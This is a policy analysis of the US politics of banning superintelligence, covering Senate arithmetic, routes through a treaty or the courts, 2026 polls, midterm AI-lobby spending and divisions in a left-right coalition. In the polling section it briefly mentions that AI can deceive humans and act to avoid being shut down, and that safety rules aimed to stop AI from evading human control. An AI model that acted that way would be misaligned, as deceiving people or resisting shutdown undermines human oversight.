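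The bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so it needs Republican support unless Democrats hold 60 seats. Reconciliation avoids the 60-vote rule, but it is limited to budget measures, and a prohibition backed by prison terms is not one. A Senate majority could abolish the rule, but the president could still veto the bill.

Overriding a veto is far harder than passing the bill. If Democrats held the smallest possible majorities, an override would need every Democrat and about one Republican in three in each chamber. Even with 240 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, Democrats would still need 50 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators. They would have to vote openly against a president of their own party on something he has called a hoax. Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, his veto of an annual defence bill that members of both parties badly wanted.

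These numbers are the best argument for a left-right coalition under Democratic majorities. Sanders and the unions can help keep Democrats together, but they have little to offer a Republican senator from a state that Trump won. Churches, parents and Bannon's audience can at least tell that senator that some of his own voters want the bill. The coalition needs about nine Republican senators to end debate. So far it has Hawley and Kennedy on the record, and they support rules narrower than a ban. Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted regulation to begin with industry, and he is retiring.

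With a president who would sign the bill, the last two rows of the table would no longer apply, and the coalition would only need to find the nine Republicans and keep the Democrats together. That cannot happen before January 2029, and waiting until then makes sense only if no company builds superintelligence first. Among the possible candidates, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland has announced a plan to regulate AI and Governor Gavin Newsom of California has signed an order to speed up independent oversight, but neither proposal is a ban.

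### Routes that avoid a vote on a ban

The president could stop some development without a new law. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Trump wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and the June episode supports that claim. But forcing a company to withdraw a finished model is easier than preventing it from training one. Courts also might not accept export controls as the basis for a general ban, and the next president could reverse the policy. More importantly, this approach depends entirely on Trump, whose opposition makes a bill so hard to pass.

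An agreement with China would also start with Trump. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A treaty would need two thirds of the senators voting, which at full attendance is 67, the same as a veto override. It would not need the House, and Republicans might find a deal that Trump had negotiated much easier to support than a bill by Sanders. Trump could also sign an executive agreement without the Senate. That would commit the government to a policy but could not by itself make it a crime for an American company to train a model, so Congress would probably have to pass a law anyway.

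The third route is through the courts. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, which signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

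The plaintiffs need to persuade a judge rather than 60 senators, and the companies cannot easily dismiss warnings that their own leaders gave. But a warning about a future catastrophe does not by itself prove an unlawful practice today. California's unfair competition law also generally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, which is difficult to show for a disaster that has not happened. Even a victory would bind only the five defendants, who would certainly appeal, and would leave other American companies and all Chinese ones free to continue. Congress could also undercut the case by overriding the state law it rests on, which gives the coalition another reason to keep fighting preemption.

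## Public opinion and the 2026 midterm elections

Most of the money in AI politics comes from people who do not want a ban on superintelligence, so supporters of a ban need voters. Polls find large majorities against building superintelligence under present conditions. The size of the majority depends on the other answers offered, and few of the polls measure whether people would change their vote over the issue.

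### What polls on a ban have found

The Future of Life Institute hired the polling firm Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 US adults about three weeks before it published the call for a prohibition. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the definition in the statement's preamble. They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. The 64% who answered "never", or only once it is safe and controllable, therefore endorsed something close to the statement's first condition, but their answer did not cover the second condition, public consent.

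The same respondents approved of several other policies. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. At least 37% must have supported both, although a pause would stop the development that the first policy allows. Respondents seem to have been expressing a general wish for caution more than a choice of policy.

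Opposition was stronger among people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do. Of the high scorers, 72% said never or not until it is safe, against 49% of the low scorers. The quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured whether people had already heard the safety researchers' case. The gap therefore does not establish that better-informed people want a ban.

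Three polls in 2026 came closer to asking about a ban. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the plan by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. Common Dreams reported the level of support but not the wording of the question. Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters in late September whether they opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reported the answers in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. In June, the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters several versions of the question, published in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

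| Poll | What respondents considered | Result | By party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once safe | Opponents resembled all adults in ideology |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree | Democrats 84%, Republicans 83% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | Not reported |
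| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards | Parties five points apart on standards |
| Common Dreams, September 2026 | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose | Democrats 72%, independents 70%, Republicans 63% |
| Mousicos, September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose | Not reported |

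The first Bryson Gillette poll surveyed all adults and offered "only once safe" as an answer, while the second surveyed registered voters and asked about companies. The drop from 64% to 58% between them is therefore not evidence that opposition fell.

Data for Progress found that 63% of Republicans supported a plan by two progressives, which is the most encouraging figure for the coalition. But the firm asked about a temporary pause and a permanent ban together, so a voter who wanted only the pause could have said yes to both. It also published its results on 9 September, two weeks before the sponsors released the plan's text, so respondents were judging a summary that presumably left out the 20-year prison terms.

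Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative in the AI Policy Institute's paired questions. A ban won easily against no regulation, but it lost two thirds of its support when voters could choose mandatory standards instead. The institute concluded that people who chose the ban mostly wanted to avoid leaving AI unregulated. That is probably right, but the comparison with standards put the ban at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the standards included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, and a voter who believes these would work has little reason to want a ban as well. Safety researchers who want a ban say that nobody knows how to make such guardrails work. Second, the ban would have stopped every system more powerful than today's, not only superintelligence.

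The 82% figure, by contrast, may overstate support. The wording is close to a conditional prohibition, but people tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement a pollster reads to them, and this one did not mention any drawbacks. Support for a conditional ban on superintelligence therefore lies between 21% and 82%, depending on how the question is worded. Other pollsters' results suggest that many people would accept less than a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

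Public opinion is clearer on preemption, and in both parties it favors the coalition's defense of state laws. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% of respondents, and 20% of Republicans, wanted to stop states from making AI rules. Half thought states should be free to legislate until a federal law exists, and another 20% thought they should be free to do so without that limit.

### What happens when China or lost benefits come up

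Opponents of a ban would spend heavily to remind voters of the benefits they would give up, so it matters whether people who recognize those benefits still support restrictions. Many did in the 2025 poll, where support held up fairly well. In that poll, 67% of adults thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 59% thought the same of competing with other countries. Yet 64% did not want it developed, or not until it was safe. At least 31% of adults must therefore have accepted the scientific argument and still opposed developing it before it was safe, and at least 23% must have done the same with the argument about competition.

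However, respondents can agree that something is a good reason without weighing it against competing goals. Two other polls asked people to choose between caution and staying ahead, and the results were very different. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that managed risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). A Politico poll in September 2026 found Americans split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

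The polls' different wording probably explains the gap better than the nine months between them, since opinion had hardly grown more relaxed about AI in that time. Fox's respondents could choose caution without accepting that China would win, whereas Politico's question said that caution could mean falling behind. Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to keep the lead, and the coalition would need their support to win over Republican senators.

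A third poll suggests that many people do not think about China unless the question raises it. In October, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked adults how important various goals were for the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so the poll ranks their concerns but does not show which one they would give up.

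Supporters of a ban usually answer the China argument by proposing an international agreement, an idea that divides voters by party. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries or act independently, and 51% chose coordination. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans favored acting alone. Republicans were more open to coordinating with allies in the AI Policy Institute's poll, but that would not help with a treaty that has to include China.

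### Whether the issue decides votes

Concern about AI is widespread but may not affect how people vote. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Most of them presumably also had opinions about prices, immigration and Trump, and a candidate could not learn from the poll which issue would matter most to them in November. Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill added that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

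The best evidence that AI matters to voters is an NBC exit poll, cited by Gage, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is high for a subject that few campaigns mentioned four years earlier. But the question combined two issues. A voter angry about a substation next to her house and a voter afraid of human extinction would both have said yes, as would an electrician who wanted more data centres. Voters can also call several issues major when an exit poll asks about them one at a time.

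Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). This spending suggests that the campaigns expected the message to matter to voters. However, opposing technology companies or data centres is not the same as calling for a ban on superintelligence.

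Concern about AI might count for more in midterm elections than in surveys, because older Americans are more likely to be concerned and vote at much higher rates than younger ones. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35.

### The Bores primary

The two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent the most against each other in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Sledge, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, counted $50.7 million in spending by the two networks across all the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) for or against Alex Bores. Stan gives slightly higher figures for Bores, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him.

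Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could reasonably count this as a success, because it had set out to defeat him as the author of a state AI safety law. It is less clear that its spending caused his defeat. His supporters outspent his attackers by nearly two to one, so spending alone would have suggested a Bores win. Manhattan Democrats also had many reasons unrelated to AI to prefer one candidate over another.

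Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not put an opponent of regulation in Congress. Leading the Future may have spent more than $8 million to replace one supporter of safety rules with another. The threat to other legislators may still have worked, since few of them will look closely at who won. But they have also seen that a candidate the industry attacks can attract $15 million in help.

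This primary is more informative than the November results in one respect. Both candidates were Democrats, so national swings between the parties could not have affected the outcome.

### The November results

Three candidates backed by Leading the Future lost competitive races. Darline Graham lost the South Carolina Senate race to the Democrat Annie Andrews, Aaron Flint lost in Montana's 1st district and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's 1st. Gage describes these as the three competitive general elections the network picked. But White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, records the network's $509,000 for Buckhout as primary spending, and Buckhout won her primary. The network also backed Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat who won Florida's 25th district. Public First's Republican arm had supported his opponent, Scott Singer.

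All four Democrats that Public First backed won: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Most of the Republicans it backed, including Singer, lost. Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer lost in Texas and Rhett Marques lost in Alabama, but Senator Pete Ricketts held his seat in Nebraska.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together attack candidates who receive the industry's help. All five of Guardrails Alliance's general-election targets lost, as did all six of Tomorrow Together's. Gage and others present this as 11 out of 11, but both groups opposed Jon Husted in the Ohio Senate race, so only ten different candidates lost.

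These results come from Associated Press calls and press reports up to 6 November, before states had certified their counts. Three are less certain than the rest. White listed Flint's race, Jay Feely's in Arizona and Jimmy Gomez's in California as too close to call on 4 November, and Gage counted all three men as losers two days later.

### Why party explains most of it

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a candidate's party might explain the outcome better than the AI money behind the candidate. Comparing Public First's Democratic and Republican candidates is a rough way to check, because the group's two arms share most of their funding and a broad aim. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safety, Public First's Republicans should have done well too. The same table can include Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races.

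| Backed by | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, competitive races | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Party predicted the results for these 13 candidates better than network support did. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of them, compared with eight for guessing that the safety side would win. Adding the candidates backed by the Alliance for a Better Future strengthens the pattern. The Alliance, a pro-AI group that supported Republicans, spent on Susan Collins in Maine, Mike Rogers in Michigan, Ashley Hinson in Iowa and Roger Marshall in Kansas, and all four lost their Senate races.

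Florida's 25th district is the clearest case because the networks' usual roles did not match the parties' results. The industry network supported the Democrat, who won, and the safety network supported the Republican.

This control is crude because there are only thirteen candidates and the groups chose them. Wiener was running in San Francisco, where no Republican was going to win. Public First supported Marques and Ricketts in their primaries, which both men won, so the general election did not really test the effect of that money. A better comparison would use margins, because wins and losses are too coarse to reveal an effect of one or two percentage points, which is about as much as campaign advertising usually achieves in a general election. If Singer lost by less than Republicans in similar districts, for example, the safety side's support might have helped him.

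The same caution applies to the groups with the perfect record. Nine of their ten targets were Republicans, many in seats that Democrats hoped to gain. If each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing without any AI money, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time. The chance would be higher in a wave year, when close races tend to go the same way. So a perfect record is not especially surprising. A Democratic wave does not obviously explain the defeat of Gomez, the one Democrat among the targets, but he is only one candidate and his race was close.

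Republicans were behind before most of the general-election advertising began. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* found in July that likely voters preferred Democrats for Congress by 53% to 42%, with Trump's approval at 39%. On White's list, Democrats won Senate races in Texas, Kansas and Iowa as well as South Carolina. The South Carolina result therefore may not have been a specific reaction to AI money, although Republicans usually win there and Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". The Texas race attracted cryptocurrency money, but White records no AI money there.

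AI may have helped to cause the wave. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. If so, comparing candidates within each party hides a real effect, because the anger would have lifted every Democrat, including those the industry supported. The AP-NORC poll points the other way, as few Americans thought a month before the election that either party had an advantage in handling AI. However, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it, and midterms are often a vote on the president. This evidence seems too mixed to put a number on AI's share of the wave.

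### What the winners and losers said

Leading the Future did not accept that it had failed. Gage quotes it telling reporters that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show who actually cares. The network can point out that most of the candidates it supported won, because most held safe seats, and that it never tried to decide which party controlled Congress. By that reasoning, its success should be measured by how its allies vote on AI bills over the next two years, which nobody can know yet.

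The other groups were keener to claim credit. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan, and its leader Brad Carson said "We showed our might". These claims overstate the success of a network that lost its most expensive race and most of its Republican candidates. Guardrails Alliance said that it wanted to make AI money "politically toxic". That goal depends more on what politicians believe about the election than on what the money did. If candidates in 2028 turn down the industry's help because they think it made Husted lose, the strategy will have worked even if he would have lost anyway.

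*Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by In These Times, argues in its title that the spending hurt the candidates it was meant to help. It may have hurt Graham, whose nickname tied her to data centres, but there is little evidence of a general pattern, since Republicans without AI money lost too. The most striking spending totals also combine industries. White found that cryptocurrency and AI groups together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races called by 4 November, but $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race.

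At least one prominent Republican drew a lesson that might help the coalition. Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, wrote in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026) that his party had lost ground on AI safety and should write Trump's accord with the AI companies into law. Such a law would be far weaker than a ban, but it would go further than Republican leaders did in September, when they promised no legislation at all.

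### The votes on data centres

Voters also decided 41 local measures about data centres. The industry lost 40 of them and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 were in Ohio. Gage counts measures in ten states, while Semafor counted nine. They varied widely. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban on data centres into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, placed financial and operating conditions on large developers that want tax breaks.

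These votes are better evidence of opinion than the candidates' races, because voters of any party could answer a question about data centres directly. A 40 to 1 result is too lopsided to be a side effect of the Democratic wave. But measures like these tend to reach the ballot where residents are already fighting a project, so the results don't show how the rest of the country would vote.

Polls on data centres tell us little about opinion on superintelligence, because many people oppose data centres over their use of electricity. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026) cites a Morning Consult poll that asked whether the country should stop building data centres to reduce demand for power, or keep building them and increase supply. Respondents preferred stopping by 45% to 38%, and it was the more popular option in both parties. A developer could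 satisfy some of these people by paying for its own power plant, without changing the models it trains.

But electricity bills probably do not fully explain the opposition to data centres. When the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no rules specific to AI, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems would have to meet safety, security and transparency rules, with protections for workers. Those rules would not lower electricity bills, so around a fifth of voters seem to have objected partly to what the data centres would be used for, or at least to letting the companies build them without conditions.

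That group is the most promising one for supporters of a ban on superintelligence, but in the same experiment regulation was enough to win them over to data centres. Voters who accept a data centre once its AI has guardrails may also accept superintelligence once a company promises guardrails, unless someone persuades them that the guardrails would not work. No poll so far has asked opponents of data centres whether they want superintelligence banned, though pollsters could easily add the question.

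### Winners who had endorsed a ban

Very few candidates campaigned for a ban. Sanders, who was not up for re-election, proposed his only two months before the election, after nearly all the primaries. Casar was running in a heavily Democratic part of Texas, where a victory would be little evidence of a ban's appeal. In their post-election accounts, Gage and White do not identify any of Public First's winners as supporters of a ban. Wiener, the best known of those winners on this subject, wrote California's Senate Bill 53, a safety law rather than a ban.

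The closest thing to a test was in Michigan's 7th district. The Democratic nominee, William Lawrence, a co-founder of the Sunrise Movement, won his primary partly by appealing to fears about data centres. In September he called for "a pause on the development of AI models and data center construction", Common Dreams reported. He appears to have won the seat, since the Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett, who was one of Tomorrow Together's targets, is on Gage's list of losers. If so, a candidate can ask for a pause and win a competitive district, at least in a very good year for Democrats. But Lawrence called for a pause rather than a ban, and he also said that AI could be of tremendous benefit to humanity.

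Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that the Democrats' possible presidential candidates were avoiding Sanders's call to pause AI. It also noted that in late 2025 most Democrats had rejected his proposal for a moratorium on data centres, and that by the following summer candidates across the political spectrum wanted state-level pauses. Positions on superintelligence could shift as quickly, but campaigners against it lack the building sites and local votes that opponents of data centres could organise around.

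## Where the coalition divides

An American law on chatbots protects American children whatever China does. But a ban on superintelligence that stopped only American companies would leave Americans in as much danger as before if a Chinese laboratory then built a system that nobody could control. Supporters of a ban therefore need a way to stop Chinese developers too, and Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon favor opposite ways of doing so.

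### China

Sanders wants to persuade Beijing. In April 2026 he held an event with two Chinese scholars of AI governance. One of them, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, acknowledged a real rivalry between the United States and China but wanted "safe zones" for cooperation on AI safety, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). At the Pro-Human Assembly in September, Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause the development of advanced AI.

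Bannon told the same audience that the United States should "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before he turned to rules for American companies. Curi reported his terms as "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology." He held this view before the coalition existed. Stepman (2025), in *Bannon Urges Hard Decoupling From China, Calls It ‘Existential’ Threat*, quoted him demanding a "hard decouple" and calling Beijing the greatest external threat to America.

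Bannon's plan does not require trusting the Chinese government. But cutting off chips would only delay Chinese laboratories, and it would give China more reason to make its own chips, which would be harder for American officials to count. If the ban on superintelligence were permanent, the embargo would have to work forever. A treaty might last longer because China would have agreed to it, but each government would need a way to catch the other cheating, probably by inspecting data centres. Someone who sees the Chinese Communist Party as an existential enemy is unlikely to expect it to cooperate.

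The two plans could coexist for some time. During the Cold War, the United States signed arms-control treaties with the Soviet Union while it and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviets. The bill by Sanders and Greg Casar also relies partly on export controls. The conflict would probably come late in the negotiations, when China asked for American chips in return for accepting limits. Sanders could agree to that, but Bannon's terms rule it out. The coalition would need Bannon's audience most at that point, because two thirds of the Senate would have to approve the treaty.

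### Congress or the president

Sanders wants Congress to create a federal department that licenses advanced AI. Bannon signed the May letter that asked Trump himself to examine and approve the most powerful models. Bannon's route is faster, but it depends entirely on who is president. Four months after the letter, Trump said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Trump seems to like the power Bannon wants him to use, but he denies the danger it is meant to address.

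David Sacks has given conservatives a reason to reject a new department. He argues that safety advocates will bring about an Orwellian future because "their solutions always favor more government centralization and control". The argument has some force, since officials who decide which companies may train advanced models could favour the president's friends. But it applies at least as strongly to Bannon's proposal, which would give that decision to one person with no statute to limit it.

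The two sides could settle this disagreement more easily than the one over China. Congress could give the power to an existing department, as Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's testing bill does, and limit how the president uses it. Personal attacks on Trump are a more awkward problem. Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing" on the same stage where Bannon spoke, and populist conservatives who hope to change the president's mind can't easily campaign beside people who insult him.

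### How long a ban should last, and whether rules are enough

People who want superintelligence banned forever would still gain something from a ban that ended once scientists and the public agreed to lift it, and a little from compulsory testing. But supporters of a conditional ban might prefer good safety rules to a permanent ban. A sponsor who insists on permanence will therefore lose votes. Asking for less will mainly lose the support of campaigners who fear that a weak law would end the debate.

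Some members would object to superintelligence even if scientists proved it was perfectly controllable. Joe Allen, a former editor on Bannon's show, told Transformer for *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* that he was never convinced AI would lead to collective ruin. He objects to transhumanism, the belief that technology can overcome human limits, because it treats human invention as superior to God's creation.

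New York politicians have compromised on a similar disagreement about data centres. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist Democrat, ordered a one-year pause on them, the first by any state. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator who had wanted three years, accepted the pause and began touring the state, including Republican areas, to build support for a longer one. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could likewise start with a fixed term and fight over renewal later. But the ban would then expire by default, so the companies would only have to block its renewal.

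### Present harms and extinction

The coalition's staff, airtime and money are limited, and its members would use them for different things. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise a July protest against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, told Transformer, "My focus is on opposing the data center." None of the protesters interviewed there seemed to know much about Humans First, the national group behind the day of action, beyond its name. If the developer abandoned the site, many of them might well stop campaigning.

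Even Casar, the ban's chief sponsor in the House, has other priorities. In August, he was planning to work with libertarian Republicans on privacy and the companies that sell personal data, and legislation on those issues could well pass before any ban does.

A few people on the left go further and see extinction warnings as publicity for the companies. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an industry critic's study of posts on X, mentions commentators such as Jim Stewartson who dismiss safety fears as hype. A union member who agreed with them would think a campaign against superintelligence helped advertise it.

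However, attention to one danger can help people campaigning about another. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that AI's salience rose more in a week than it had in the past year. A parent who wanted a hearing about chatbots probably found it easier to get one that week. Money is harder to share, because the institute cannot spend the same dollar on both a child-safety advertisement and a treaty campaign.

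### What the alliance costs its members

The harshest left-wing criticism comes from the World Socialist Web Site, which accused Sanders and the union leaders of "politically legitimizing the fascist right" by appearing with Bannon and Amy Kremer. It argued that the alliance would weaken opposition to Trump, and pointed out that Marsha Blackburn, another speaker, has promised to deport immigrants "whether it takes planes, trains or starships". The site is far to the left of most American progressives, but its point about Blackburn is awkward for a union with immigrant members, who may reasonably ask whether AI is important enough for their leaders to share a platform with her.

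Less radical people have similar doubts. Before the Kenilworth protest, some progressives emailed Spaziani that they feared Humans First also stood for white nationalism, immigration raids and attacks on women's rights. She dismissed this, saying that her allegiance was to neither party, and praised the data centre's developer for uniting people "from all different walks of life" against it. Other writers on the left are more welcoming. The New Republic's *IT’S A GOOD THING* called the letter that Bannon and Kremer signed a "remarkable appeal", although it also listed several signatories' roles in contesting the 2020 election.

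Sanders answers such objections by saying that the issue belongs to neither side. He told the Assembly that regulating AI is "as American as apple pie". That is a good reason for both sides to support the same law, but it does not explain why they need to appear together at events.

Conservatives object both to progressive allies and to safety donors. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* accused Humans First of using a "leftist network" to organise its protests. An observer from the Lexington Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, attended a demonstration in Charles Town, West Virginia, that peaked at 12 to 15 people. The resulting article, *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, concluded that there was "no evidence" that Humans First was conservative. This is hard to accept, given that Kremer helped to found the Tea Party movement and several of her advisers worked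 for Trump. The group's spokesman, Chris Barron, defended the presence of liberals with anti-Trump signs by saying that Trump's movement had grown by converting people.

The objection about donors is stronger. Kremer has denied taking money from Dustin Moskovitz, but she told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid a start-up loan from the Center for AI Safety. She would not say how much the loan was for. Moskovitz's grant-maker, which is also Transformer's main funder, gave the center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Kremer's denial may be literally true, but conservatives can still fairly ask who paid for the group's launch. She could answer much of this criticism by publishing the terms of the loan.

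Many of the critics have interests of their own. Jordan Schachtel, who called Humans First an effective-altruist vehicle in Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, advises Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI group. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future. These ties suggest that they would have opposed Humans First whoever paid for it, though that does not make their questions about donors wrong.

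### How opponents can split the coalition

One way to split a coalition is to give a member what it wants in a narrow law. The White House tried this in June 2026. According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), it offered to support three measures if Congress blocked state AI laws. Two of them, the Kids Online Safety Act and federal age verification, were aimed at parents' concerns. The third, the NO FAKES Act, deals with unauthorised digital copies of people and was aimed at performers' concerns. Free-speech groups objected, and Congress has not passed the trade.

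A narrow law on electricity prices could divide the coalition in a similar way. In September the House prepared to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to protect residents from higher energy costs caused by data centres. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported that no vote on wider AI rules was expected soon. Representatives may only have wanted to please angry voters before an election, and there is no evidence that they meant to divide the coalition. There is also no documented case of a group leaving the coalition after getting a narrow law, but neither offer has really tested the members, since none has yet had to choose between a finished law and its allies.

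Opponents can also call the cause foreign or partisan. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed some of the opposition to data centres on "foreign-sourced dark money", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that pro-AI groups then asked Congress to investigate. The groups had found posts against data centres from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, but admitted they could not say how many came from China or its proxies. Some of the posts repeated accurate American news stories.

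OpenAI reported a cluster of accounts from China that spread messages against data centres. But experts quoted in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* doubted the claims about Chinese funding and thought that any interference was adding to existing anger. A Gallup survey in May found that 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, far more than a few foreign accounts could plausibly have persuaded.

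Sanders's April event gave opponents better material. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, published in the conservative Daily Wire, stressed Tsinghua University's links to the Chinese state and quoted Marc Andreessen calling the scholars' involvement "concerning". Greenfield (2026), in *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, extended the charge of partnering with China to the Future of Life Institute and the Assembly, though he also thought there were good reasons to worry about AI. Meeting Chinese scholars is not evidence of working for Beijing, and nobody could negotiate a treaty without such meetings. But opponents who make the charge exploit the coalition's worst disagreement, because every step Sanders takes toward a treaty makes him a more embarrassing ally for Bannon.

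Attacks using the partisan label have been louder and more organised. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including "doomer cult" and links to the "woke left". All nine spiked after Coxon resigned. Many of the accounts belonged to people or groups tied to the industry or the White House, although some of the most frequent posters had no known ties. Johnston looked for accounts that promoted these attacks, so his data show who was active but not how common the attacks were on X. The spike could also reflect shared outrage as well as coordination. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* provides better evidence of payment. It found that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to share largely pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". One post was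 labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm.

The split in Humans First is the clearest case of such labels dividing the alliance. Kremer gave practical reasons for it, but Transformer judged that conservative attacks on the group's donors and allies also seem to have played a significant role. Allen, who wanted a nonpartisan movement, left because of the split. By late summer the left wing was still becoming a separate organisation, and its leader, the progressive organiser Alexander McCoy, had also left. The critics attacked the conservative version of the group at least as hard as before.

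The third tactic is an appeal to loyalty. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 14 September Trump put fears about AI on the same list of "hoaxes" as the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of spreading panic. Republicans who worried about AI could now appear to side with the president's enemies. Bannon, Blackburn and Chip Roy still spoke at the Assembly the next day. No prominent conservative signatory is known to have withdrawn from the 2025 statement out of loyalty to Trump.

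Presidential pressure seems to work better on legislators. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable". Fiefia then ousted a sitting senator and will join that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill might have failed without the letter, and he may have won for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, other Republican legislators can see that defying the White House on AI did not end his career.

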